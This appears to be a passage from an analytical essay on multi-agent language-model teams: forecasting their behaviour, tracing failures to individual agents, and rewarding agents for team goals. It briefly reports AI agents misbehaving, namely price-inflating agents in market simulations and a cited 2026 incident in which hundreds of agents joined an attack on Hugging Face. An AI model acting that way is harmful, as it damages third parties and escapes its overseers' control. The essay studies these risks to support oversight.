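The naming game supports their first reason. Anyone who tested a single Llama agent before it had interacted with others would have predicted the wrong word for a group of six to choose. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli, who worked on the naming-game study, makes the same point about an earlier experiment, in which groups could strongly favour one name although none of their members did so alone.

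But Flint and colleagues' successful forecasts also came from measurements of individual agents. The simple test failed because it measured agents only with an empty memory, while the successful forecasts used measurements for every memory an agent could have. So measurements of individual agents can predict a group's behaviour if they cover the agents' responses to everything they might encounter.

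For most real teams, nobody can do that. Even in the naming game, doubling the memory to ten encounters would raise the number of states from 1,365 to about 1.4 million, and a coding agent's memory can contain thousands of lines of text. Small changes of wording can matter too. In market simulations by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, cited by Baronchelli, language-model agents charged more than competitive prices, and harmless-looking changes to their instructions altered how far prices rose. Bariach and Law's claim therefore seems right in practice for open-ended work, though not because groups are unpredictable in principle.

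Their second reason is largely untested here, since every population in the naming game consisted of copies of one model. It is also partly about safety rather than prediction. If captains who ignore the warning do better and others copy them, it is easy to predict that more boats will ignore it, which would be a bad outcome.

### Testing for team-level structure

The agents in the naming game had no common goal. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups that did, and tested whether they behaved as more than a collection of individuals.

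In Riedl's game, ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are. Suppose the target is 45 and every agent guesses 4, for a total of 40. If they all respond by guessing 5, the total is 50, and if they all go back to 4, it is 40 again. They can reach 45 only by guessing different numbers, for example if five agents guess 4 and five guess 5.

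The test uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Some information exists only in a combination. If two people toss coins and win a prize when the coins match, seeing one coin says nothing about the result, but seeing both settles it. Information theorists call this synergy. Riedl's main measure of it is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

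V is the group's total error in a round, and Xₖ is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of the individual guesses do. Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the same data to rule out chance.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules. The second added a persona for each agent, with details such as an occupation and personality traits, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

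Taken together, the groups showed strong evidence of synergy, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Yet only about 3.5% of the groups passed the test individually, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The overall result must therefore come from a weak signal spread across many groups. The test gives good evidence of synergy across a large collection of groups but cannot reliably show whether a particular group has it.

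On average, the current guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error only when the prompt told agents to think about the others, not with the other two prompts. Adding this one instruction thus made the groups more predictable, but not significantly more successful. Across all groups, neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success on its own, but groups with high levels of both did better.

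*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) treats Riedl's work as a way of checking whether a team is greater than the sum of its parts. Such a check would be useful because developers often claim that it is after seeing only that a team outscored one agent. But the test would be hard to apply to a coding team because it needs a number for each agent in every round and a meaningful total. Riedl's results also come from a single game. Other capable models gave similar results, but the small Llama 8B mostly kept swinging between high and low totals, and some agents running Qwen3 got stuck in endless reasoning.

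### Forecasting a team's average results

A manager usually wants to know whether a team will do a job better than one agent. Amdahl's law gives a rough limit on how much faster a team can be, but it does not predict the quality of the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical model for predicting success rates.

The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. It compared single agents with four kinds of team: independent agents whose answers were simply joined together, agents under a central orchestrator, peers who debated, and a hybrid with an orchestrator and discussion among peers. Teams and single agents had matched computing budgets. The changes below are relative to a single agent's success rate.

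| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |

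The average effect of using a team was a loss of 0.3%, with a 95% range from a loss of 59% to a gain of 77%. The average is therefore almost no help in predicting what will happen on a particular job.

The statistical model predicts success rates from the capability of the language model, the numbers of tools and agents, a single agent's success rate, and measurements of coordination such as the number of messages. On combinations that were not used to fit it, the model had an R² of 0.373, which means it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates. Perfect predictions would account for 100%, and always predicting the average would account for 0%. With a different measure of capability, the figure rose to 41%.

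Most of that predictive power came from the capability of the model and the numbers of tools and agents. A version with only four parameters, based on these facts, reached an R² of 0.360. Adding 16 more parameters, most of them related to coordination, raised it by just 0.013, far less than the variation between test rounds. The paper calls the full version the best by AIC, a score that penalizes extra parameters and where lower is better, but the reported scores show that it is the worst of the four versions compared.

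Kim and colleagues had more success at choosing between arrangements. They identified the best one in 87% of unseen cases, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model that used capability alone. This is easier than predicting a success rate, because a forecast can be far too high for every arrangement and still rank them correctly. The unseen cases came from the same six benchmarks, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds of job.

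The study suggests, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table contains exceptions on both sides. Single agents were well below 45% on Terminal-Bench, but teams gained almost nothing there. On WorkBench, single agents were well above 45%, and the best team still gained 6%. Whether the job can be divided matters more. In financial analysis, separate agents can study the news, company filings and operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and splitting them up mostly adds messages. If the rule still holds for today's stronger models, single agents will be the better choice for more jobs than they were in the study.

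The paper reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and agents under an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures are not failure rates but estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text that the agents produced. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

### Forecasting who does what

The best evidence on individual choices comes from Sinishaw and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots. Robots running copies of the same model often agreed on which of them should have a contested goal. The experiments produced 8,511 conflicts, 82% of them between only two robots. Two robots that each named a winner at random would agree half the time. Copies of the two Gemma 4 models agreed at the first attempt in 96.6% and 99.0% of conflicts, while the weakest model did little better than chance.

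If copies agree 99% of the time, an observer could probably predict the winner by putting the same question to one more copy. The researchers did not test this, and it would depend on the conditions they set. They gave every copy the same description of the conflict and the same distances, and told it in the prompt that the other robots ran identical models. They also set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's output, to zero. Two coding agents that have spent an hour on different files would have much less in common.

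A fixed rule makes individual choices even easier to predict. An earlier study, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (Ismayilov, Wen and colleagues, 2025), used a rule that gave every contested goal to the robot with the lowest number. Anyone who has the robots' rankings can work out the result without consulting a model. However, the rule made the team slightly slower on average. When Sinishaw and colleagues replaced it with the models' own decisions, the average time fell by 0.28 to 2.76 steps, depending on the model, and failed trials fell from 37 to 9. Yet with every model, some trials took longer than they had under the rule.

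Frequent changes of plan can make agents harder to predict and less effective. In a study by Ismayilov and colleagues, agents running the LLaVA model re-ranked their goals at every step. They needed 28.0 steps on average, compared with 20.5 for robots with randomly assigned goals, partly because they kept switching goals. Agents running GPT-4.1 also re-ranked at every step, but their rankings were more stable and they needed only 15.1 steps.

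Instructions can give agents more stable habits. In Riedl's game, giving each agent a persona increased the number of groups containing agents that differed consistently, such as by guessing higher than the others. Adding an instruction to think about other agents increased the number further. A stable identity might therefore help an observer predict an agent's next move. Dochkina's agents invented thousands of role names, which suggests that job titles are much less predictable when agents choose them afresh for each assignment.

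None of these experiments shows that anyone can predict which agent will write the parser when a team of coding agents divides up an unfamiliar job. The successful predictions come from small problems with few options, where each agent's information is known.

### Forecasting rare harmful events

Predicting how often a team will succeed gives little information about the harm it might do when it fails. A team that succeeds 95% of the time might leave the remaining jobs unfinished, or it might delete a customer's database in one of them. Kim and colleagues' model would count both outcomes as failures. Lerman and colleagues' simpler equations work best when departures from average behaviour, such as rare accidents, don't matter.

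Testing can put an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is often too high to be reassuring. If a harmful event has probability q in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. After n runs without a harmful event, q could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 300 clean runs are compatible with a 1% risk, and a company that then used the team 10,000 times could expect up to 100 incidents. This calculation also assumes that real jobs resemble the tests.

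Correlation between agents has its largest effect on the chance that many of them join in the same harmful action. Suppose each of 16 agents has a 1% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that ten or more join is about 1 in 13 quadrillion. If they are copies that all react in the same way, it is 1 in 100. Agents can also influence one another through messages, as in July 2026, when about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to figures in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

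Harm can also arise when every agent follows its own rule correctly. Baronchelli recalls two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs tracked each other in 2011 until a biology textbook cost more than $23 million. Suppose one program always sets its price 1% below the other's, and the other always sets its price 25% above. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they raise the price by about 24% each cycle, making it more than eight times as high after ten cycles. Anyone who could see both rules could have predicted this with simple arithmetic, but the rules of agents with different owners are rarely in one place.

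A team's behaviour can also depend on the number of agents. Flint and colleagues warn that tests may miss risks that appear only in groups of a certain size. A developer who tested five Llama agents in the naming game would not have seen the reversal that began with six. Finding no problems in a team of 16 is therefore limited evidence that a team of 160 will have none, even if every agent runs the same model with the same instructions.

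## When a team fails, can the failure be traced to one agent?

Explaining a failure should be easier than predicting one, because the investigator has the trace and knows how the job ended. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can explain failures automatically. In most of these tests, the model must name one agent and one step, which assumes that one agent is responsible for each failure.

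### Two definitions of the decisive step

Suppose the crash in the coding example came about in four steps:

1. B writes a parser that crashes on an empty file.
2. C writes tests, none of which uses an empty file.
3. A looks over the tests and approves the release.
4. C releases the package.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) traces a failure to the earliest step whose correction would have saved the task. The investigator imagines that the agent acted correctly at a given step, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps adjusting to the correction. If the task would then have succeeded, the step is a "decisive error". The coding job has three decisive errors, because B could have handled empty files, C could have tested one, and A could have asked for such a test. B's error came first, so B is responsible.

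*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. B's bug did not make failure inevitable, because C or A could still have caught it. The paper attributes a missed check to the agent assigned to do it, so if A was the team's reviewer, the decisive step is A's approval.

The formal definition is stricter than this. It counts failure as inevitable only if every possible continuation fails, and C could still have tried an empty file just before the release. Read literally, the definition would make the release itself the decisive step. An investigator can stop at A's approval only because reviewing was A's job.

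The first definition is useful for finding and repairing the faulty code, and the second for doing the same with the safeguard that should have caught it.

### How accurately can a language model find the culprit?

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm had generated 126 of the systems, and people had built the other one. The systems had to answer questions that required steps such as searching the web. The researchers then used GPT-4o as a judge, giving it the question and a log of what the agents had written. In half of the tests, they also gave it the correct answer.

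The judge read the logs in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly splitting the log in half and choosing the half it thought contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and going step by step worked best for naming the step, with 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12%.

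Finding the agent responsible is easier than finding the step, partly because the test is less strict. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, since the same agent may act many times.

Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. The three experts who labelled the failures found the work hard too. They spent 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

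Chen and colleagues thought the judges had seen too little, because the logs showed what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it had received. In the coding example, such a log would show that C wrote no test for empty files, but not whether C had been told to leave them out. They estimated that developers could not use these logs to reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures. They therefore collected 220 new failures with full traces, including each agent's inputs, the tools it used and the design of the system.

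A third approach gives the judge a better procedure. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model marks every suspicious step and draws a graph of which steps led to which. It links two steps only if it judges that the later one depended on the earlier one and that the earlier one was enough to cause it. The model uses the graph to propose a decisive error. A second model then simulates correcting the log one step at a time and predicts the team's answer after each correction. Among the steps near the proposed error, it chooses as decisive one whose correction brings the predicted answer closer to the true one.

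In one case, an agent returned incomplete definitions of a programming language, an orchestrator passed them on, and a third agent invented an answer from them. Correcting either of the first two steps would not have been enough, so DCFA attributed the failure to the third agent's step. When no single correction would make a task succeed, Wang and colleagues define the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. They measure the reduction by the similarity between two texts, which is crude here because the correct answer was a single character.

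The main results were as follows:

| Test | What the judge saw | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Agents' outputs, with the correct answer in half of the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Agents' outputs and the correct answer | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full trace and the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Full trace, the correct answer and replays | 66.7% | 33.3% |
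| Wang and colleagues, short logs | Agents' outputs and the correct answer | Not reported | 44.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, long logs | Agents' outputs and the correct answer | Not reported | 20.7% |

The second and third rows are the most informative comparison because only the evidence changed. Full traces raised step accuracy from 17% to about 30%, but it fell to 26.1% without the correct answer. Wang and colleagues' figures are averages over six language models on Zhang and colleagues' failures. The best single model reached 53.2% on the short logs, which average about nine steps, and 24.1% on the long ones, which average about 52.

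More recent figures are higher. *BLADE* (2026) reports an average of 66.8% for agents and 57.6% for steps across five sets of failures. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes DuoTrace, a filter that removes irrelevant details from a trace before another method judges it. With DuoTrace, the best method named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%.

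Better methods account for only part of these gains. In BLADE's tests, a judge that simply read the whole log found the right step 52.0% of the time. Wang and colleagues tried the same method with GPT-5 and got 15.9% on short logs and 3.5% on long ones. BLADE's tests include failures that researchers created by inserting an error, which may be easier to trace, and its other failures may be easier too. Even at the best of these rates, a manager who acted on the judge's answer would fix the wrong step in more than four cases out of ten.

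Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers. Kim and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that many failures have more than one plausible explanation. Three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 logs for the study, and they disagreed about the failure step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another would accept a team that started by writing code. When the researchers asked language models for several answers, the answers matched many of the experts' different views.

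A clear definition seems to reduce the disagreement. Chen and colleagues' three annotators had full traces and a rule about roles. Before they discussed any cases, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But annotators can also agree by following a rule that identifies the wrong cause. In the coding example, all three would name A if the rule told them to, even though the bug is in B's parser.

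### When two agents are both at fault

Two variations on the coding job show where the search for a single culprit breaks down.

- **Missed checks.** The parser already contains the bug. Either C or A could have caught it by trying an empty file, but neither does.
- **Separate errors.** B's parser crashes on empty files, and A's documentation gives the wrong installation command. The customer checks both and rejects the package if either is wrong.

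In the case of the missed checks, each omission is a decisive error because correcting either one would have saved the package. Zhang and colleagues' rule selects the earlier omission, so the other agent would be blamed if C and A had made the same omissions in the opposite order. In the case of the separate errors, the rule identifies no agent, because correcting either error would leave the other.

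Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no question with a number. An agent's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent alone. An agent that is not a cause at all gets 0. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one more vote mattered, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6.

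In the case of the missed checks, either A or C could have prevented the failure alone, so k is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1 for each. With the separate errors, correcting B's parser would have prevented the failure only if A's documentation had also been right. One other thing has to change, so k is 1 and B's responsibility is 1/2. A's responsibility is also 1/2, for the same reason.

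The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a result among the participants. It starts with a job that has no errors, adds the errors one at a time, and records which one turns success into failure. An agent's value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

| Error added | Missed checks | Separate errors |
|---|---|---|
| First | Adds 0, because the other agent still makes its check | Adds 1, because one error is enough |
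| Second | Adds 1, because now nobody checks | Adds 0, because the package has already failed |

With two agents, each comes first in half of the orders, so each agent's value is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 for the missed checks and (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 for the separate errors.

The degree of responsibility is more useful for planning repairs. A value of 1 means that correcting this agent's error alone would have prevented the failure, and 1/2 means that one other error also had to be corrected. The Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases, so an engineer couldn't tell from it whether the team needed one repair or two.

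Chockler and Halpern also suggest using their measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. If a success depends on a single component, that component has a responsibility of 1 for it. If C and A both try an empty file and either check would catch the bug, each has a responsibility of 1/2 for the success, and the team would still catch the bug without one of them.

The Shapley value is better for dividing a fixed amount, such as the cost of a repair, because the values always add up to the whole. Degrees of responsibility add up to 2 for the missed checks and 1 for the separate errors, so they cannot be used as percentages of a bill. Neither measure determines who is legally liable.

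Both numbers depend on which events the investigator counts as possible causes. The missed checks mattered only because B had written a faulty parser. If B's bug counts as a third possible cause, the failure needed all three errors. A, B and C then each have a responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3.

The order of events can matter too. Suppose the installation command is wrong, so the customer never runs the parser. The parser's bug would have caused a failure, but it played no part in this one. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first. Both children count as causes in a model that records only who threw. The second child no longer counts as a cause once the model also records whose rock hit the bottle.

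Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent knew beforehand. Suppose C thought the parser had a 50% chance of crashing on empty files and A had an 80% chance of checking for this. C's omission would cause a failure only if the bug existed and A missed it, so C's degree of blame is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, even though its responsibility turned out to be 1. An investigator could instead use the probabilities C should have had, which might be quite different if C was overconfident.

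The degree of responsibility matches ordinary judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which this measure predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than a simple test of whether one change would have altered the result did.

Some newer tools can blame several agents or none. *VerifyMAS* (2026) tells the judge to list every agent that contributed to a failure, to leave out those that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, and to return an empty list if the evidence is too weak. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies Chockler and Halpern's measure to teams of robots and language models. In live tests on mathematics problems, its error in assigning responsibility was about a third as large as a language-model judge's. In a second test, with cases based on robot accidents, it blamed no agent when the accident was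 genuine, whereas the judges always blamed one. Du and Chen built the second test themselves, so it needs repeating on failures that others have collected.

### What changes when agents choose their own roles

None of the three main systems in these benchmarks is a self-organising team. Magentic-One has an orchestrator and agents with fixed roles, Captain-Agent has a controller that assembles a team for each job, and SWE-Agent is a single agent whose parts Chen and colleagues treat as separate components. The definitions also assume exactly one agent acts at each step. Carlini's 16 agents worked at the same time without a leader, so the published accuracy figures may be too high for such teams.

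Self-chosen roles make omissions especially hard to judge. Chen and colleagues could attribute a missed check to a verifier because someone had appointed one. If C only announced that it would "handle the tests", an investigator has to decide whether that included testing empty files. Under Du and Chen's system, an agent is culpable only if it breached a recorded duty and the breach made a difference. This protects agents that follow the rules, but in a team with no recorded duties, no agent would be culpable, however obvious the missing check.

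When no agent has been assigned a check, every agent that could have made it is equally involved. Suppose a program crashes on an empty file, and any of 16 agents could have tested that case but none did. Any one of them could have prevented the crash alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/16. These values follow from the definitions, but they don't help a manager decide which agent to change.

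A failure is also hard to trace when no agent claimed a task, because the omission leaves no step in the trace. A judge that must return a step number has to choose another step, such as the one where an agent marked the whole job complete. An abstention, which Dochkina's experiments allowed, does leave a record, but each agent may have had a good reason to abstain even if the team left the task undone.

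Sometimes the coordination protocol causes the failure. The three agents that claimed the same first task in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment each made a sensible choice, given the list they saw. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this diffuse causation, where the harm comes from the interaction of many reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. Even with better records, an investigator can attribute the result only to the participating agents together.

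Failures that can't be traced to one agent may be common. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 traces in which poor coordination and flawed system design did as much harm as individual models' errors.

Attributing a failure to all the agents together still leaves out whoever designed the protocol. Mieczkowski and colleagues could find the protocol's effect because they compared many runs, some with preassigned tasks and some with tasks the agents claimed themselves. An investigator with the trace of one failed run can't make that comparison and will probably find that each agent behaved sensibly.

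Comparing many runs can also reveal which agents need attention, but this works best when roles are fixed. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system, even though the methods were often wrong about individual cases. That agent always browsed the web, so a developer knew what to improve. If C is a tester today and writes the parser tomorrow, a developer can learn little about what to change from its total number of failures. The developer would have to group failures by task instead, which is harder when agents invent a new role name for every job.

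### Can replaying a run settle the cause?

To test whether B's parser caused the failure, an investigator could restore the coding team to the moment when B wrote it, substitute a parser that handles empty files, and let the agents continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about what in an agent's history caused a failure need this kind of evidence. Someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred in the same run.

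Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment called ChainSWE, in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correctly repaired code, but only 36.5% when they continued from the code that earlier attempts had left.

One replay is rarely enough, because an agent may act differently each time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore replays a run many times from each step, without correcting anything, and measures how often the run fails. It identifies the cause as the last step from which a new attempt still clearly changes the result. Suppose the coding team fails in 30 of 100 replays that start with B's parser, in 60 of 100 that start with C's tests, and in all 100 that start with A's review, because A approves the tests every time. By this rule, the cause is C's step.

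B is at fault for the crash under the first definition, A under the second and C under Shah's rule. A's review has no effect in the replays because A never does it properly. Shah's rule measures what the agents would probably do if they tried again, while the other two definitions depend on what they should have done.

Replays can also count the same failure twice. Suppose a job fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time. A run has failed, and the investigator replays it:

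- **From the second step.** The first step stays wrong, so the job fails 30% of the time. The second step seems to account for 70 percentage points.
- **From the first step.** Both steps happen afresh, so the job fails 9% of the time. The first step seems to account for 91 points.

The two effects add up to 161 points, but the failure rates of the failed run and a fresh attempt differ by only 91. The Shapley value corrects this by averaging each step's effect over two cases. Keeping one step wrong raises the failure rate by 21 points, from 9% to 30%, if the other step is free to change, and by 70 points, from 30% to 100%, if the other is also kept wrong. The average is 45.5 points for each step, so the two values add up to 91. In a simulated example with these probabilities, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples, and the method does not cover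 tools with real side effects, such as sending an email.

A replay with a correction also needs a control. Suppose the team succeeds in 70 of 100 replays with a corrected parser step, and in 60 of 100 when the original parser step is run again. The ten-point difference could easily be chance, and the original failure might have been bad luck, so the 70 successes are not strong evidence against B. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) mentions a method, ReplayRCA, that makes this comparison by pairing each changed action with a replay of the original one.

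Even an unchanged replay may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. The saved copies were identical, and five replays from each copy always agreed with one another. But the replays differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the saved states left out the random-number generator's position. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 replays matched the original.

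This experiment shows that agreement among replays is poor evidence that they match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurement of that match for any of the replay methods they examined. The experiment does not show that earlier studies reached wrong conclusions, because it used a fixed program instead of a language model and the final score never changed.

Correcting only part of the record can create an impossible situation. If an investigator edits the messages so that B reports a correct parser but leaves the faulty code in the shared folder, C will have a message that contradicts the file. The investigator has to change both to find the full effect of the bug.

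Some methods avoid these difficulties by testing less. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-runs short programming and mathematics tasks but uses a language model to predict the result for web browsing. Chen and colleagues change the input to a suspected step and watch only the next three steps, because later chance events would obscure the effect. Their replays raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, but doing well over three steps doesn't prove that the team would have finished the job.

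Long jobs are also expensive to replay. Replaying Carlini's $20,000 compiler project twenty times from the beginning would cost about $400,000, and adding twenty control replays would double that.

Teams that work in parallel are the hardest to reproduce. Du and Chen can repeat a run exactly only if they fix the model, the software and the random numbers, and process requests one at a time. Processing several requests together changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change what an agent writes. Their system also uses only recorded messages, so it would miss much of how agents affected one another in a team like Carlini's, where they did so through shared code.

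When agents claim their own tasks, small differences in timing can change who does what. If a replay starts before the claims and B is slightly slower than in the original run, A may take the parser, and the step under investigation never happens. An investigator can force each agent to claim the same tasks as before, but then cannot use the replay to find out whether the claims caused the failure.

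## How can a goal be specified for a team rather than for each agent?

A user who orders a software package wants a result from the whole team, but each agent acts on its own instructions and estimates. In the coding job, B's parser passed the tests and C's tests ran, yet the package crashed on an empty file. A developer could tell C to test empty files, but that would not prevent the next failure that falls outside every agent's task.

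### Effects missing from the utility calculation

Gerkey and Matarić write that a team would ideally maximize its overall performance directly. But that performance is often hard to measure while the team is working, and it is usually unclear in advance how each allocation would change it. Agents therefore use utility as a substitute. Externalities are the effects on the team that the utility calculation leaves out.

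Suppose A's utility for writing the parser is 12 and B's is 10, but A's code is so tangled that C needs 5 more units of effort to test it. The team gains 12 − 5 = 7 if A writes the parser and 10 if B does. An auction gives the job to A, because A's bid doesn't include C's extra effort. Better calibration would not help, since A has estimated its own quality and effort correctly. Externalities can also be benefits. If B's tidy code saves C time, B's bid is lower than the team's gain.

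Gerkey and Matarić advise including every relevant aspect of the robots and their environment in the calculation. Someone who knows that A's code is hard to test can subtract 5 from A's bid. But nobody could have corrected for the empty file, because nobody had thought of it.

### Paying agents for the difference they make

Wolpert and Tumer worked on this problem for agents that learn from rewards. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), they describe a reward equal to the team's result minus the result without the agent:

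Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Agent i's reward is G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ), where G is the team's result, z is what all the agents do, and z₋ᵢ is the same except that agent i does nothing. This is now usually called a difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer called it the Wonderful Life reward, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

Suppose two agents can fix a bug worth 10 and another worth 6, and both choose the first. The team gets only 10, since fixing the same bug twice adds nothing. The table compares three ways of rewarding the agents:

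| Reward | Both fix the first bug | B switches to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the agent's own bug | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 6 |
| Team's result | A 10, B 10 | A 16, B 16 |
| Difference reward | A 0, B 0 | A 10, B 6 |

Suppose agents A and B are both fixing a bug worth 10, while another worth 6 goes unfixed. If each agent's reward is the value of the bug it fixes, B would lose 4 by switching to the other bug, so both agents stay where they are. A difference reward instead gives each agent the team's result minus what the result would have been without that agent. Each agent then gets 10 − 10 = 0, because the other would have fixed the bug anyway. If B switches, the team's result is 16. It would have been 10 without B and 6 without A, so B's reward rises from 0 to 6 and A's from 0 to 10.

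Splitting a bug's value between the agents that fix it would also work here, because B's reward would rise from 5 to 6 if it switched. But if the second bug were worth only 4, B would stay and the team would miss out on that 4. With the difference reward, B would still get 4 for switching and nothing for staying.

The second term in the formula does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's behaviour that raises its reward raises the team's result by the same amount. Rewarding every agent with the team's whole result also has this property, but it makes learning difficult in a large team. In one of Wolpert and Tumer's test problems, 168 agents each choose a night of the week to visit a bar. If the contributions of the other 167 agents varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 5, their total would have a standard deviation of about 65 for reasons unrelated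 to the remaining agent's choice. If one night were worth 6 more to the team than another, that agent would have to try each about 900 times to be reasonably sure which is better.

The difference reward subtracts what the other agents would have achieved anyway, which *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* describes as removing noise to leave the signal. According to *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures*, many simulations confirm its advantage. Some noise usually remains because, as *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* points out, a reward generally can't both match the team's goal and be free of other agents' influence. For example, B earns 6 for fixing the second bug only if A has not fixed it too.

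An honest bidder's gain in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction has almost the same form as the difference reward. In the earlier example, B bid honestly and gained 1, because the total value was 11 with B and 10 without it. To find the total without B, the auctioneer works out the best new assignment for the remaining agents, whereas the difference reward is calculated with their actions unchanged.

To use difference rewards, a developer needs a number for the team's result and a way to estimate what that number would have been without each agent. This is easy for two bugs with known values, but rerunning Carlini's compiler project without each of the 16 agents in turn would cost about $300,000. The agents also have to respond to rewards, and language-model agents that start every session without a memory cannot learn from rewards given in earlier sessions, although a developer could use those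 rewards to train the model.

The method can fail even with accurate numbers. If both agents are on the first bug and each learns that it would earn 6 by switching, both may switch at once and earn 0 again. This is a particular risk for copies of one model. Agents can also get stuck when an improvement requires two of them to change together. Suppose A and B are fixing bugs worth 6 and 4, while a third bug, worth 20, needs both of them. An agent that moves to the third bug alone earns nothing, so neither moves. If both moved, each would earn 20. Their rewards would total 40 although the team's result is only 20, so difference rewards can't be used to divide a fixed budget.

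Difference rewards also depend on the team's result, G, being defined correctly. They account for agents' effects on one another, such as C's extra effort. But if G counts the bugs that agents fix and not the new ones they create, every agent has an incentive to pursue the wrong goal.

### When agents vote on whether the goal is met

A team could instead have its agents judge the finished work together. Pooling judgments often improves them. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A*, the philosopher Christian List describes Nicholas Miller's study of multiple-choice exams. Miller created an imaginary student who gave the class's most common answer to each question, and this student scored well above the class average.

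Voting is less straightforward when the questions are logically connected. Suppose a manager tells three agents to release a package if and only if the tests pass and the package meets its specification. They disagree about the facts:

| | Do the tests pass? | Is the specification met? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
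| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent has applied the rule correctly, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the release that follows from them. Researchers in judgment aggregation, the study of how groups combine their members' judgments, call this the discursive dilemma. List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can always avoid such contradictions if it treats all agents alike and decides every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

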